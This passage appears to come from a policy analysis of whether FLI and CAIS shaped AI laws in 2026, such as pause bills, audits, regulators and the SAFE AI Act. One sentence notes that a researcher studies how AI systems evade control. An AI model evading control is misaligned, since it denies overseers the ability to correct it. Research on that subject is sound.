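| A halt to training more powerful systems | Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI; limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act | Not law |
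| Outside audits | The American task force's order to hire safety auditors | Deadline of 31 December 2026 |
| New regulators | The European Commission's AI Office; a Commerce Department regulator in three US bills | In force in Europe, not law in the US |
| Tracking of powerful models | Notification under the EU AI Act; reporting under Biden's order | In force in Europe, repealed in the US |
| Liability for harm | Developers' liability in the SAFE AI Act | Not law |

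Most of these resemblances are weak evidence of influence, because many other groups have called for audits, regulators and liability. The halt is more distinctive, and two members of Congress have included one in a bill. Sanders had also endorsed the declaration that FLI promoted.

Even here, FLI shares the credit with others. In February 2026, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Transformer. He also appeared in a video with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI systems evade control. The wider movement therefore had access to him. Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly who proposed the ban or wrote its text.

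Neither organization appears to have influenced the White House's response. The known causes of the June order are Mythos and concern about cyberattacks. Company executives negotiated the September accord, and an intelligence chief runs the task force. A nonprofit may have briefed officials in private, as RAND's researchers did in 2023, but no official has said so, whereas Kai Zenner described FLI's work on the AI Act.

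FLI and CAIS have a stronger claim to influence in Europe and California, though it rests on earlier work. FLI argued for duties on general-purpose models in 2021 and 2022, and the Commission can now enforce such duties. CAIS's political arm sponsored a bill that Newsom vetoed, and the veto led him to appoint the experts behind SB 53. These laws would still apply if FLI and CAIS had done nothing in 2026, which fits Haas's account of lasting influence.

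The hardest case is the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow. It is close to what FLI wanted in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for a slowdown by the time the Act's sponsors published the draft. Earlier versions could help by showing whether the clause first appeared after a meeting with FLI or after one with OpenAI.
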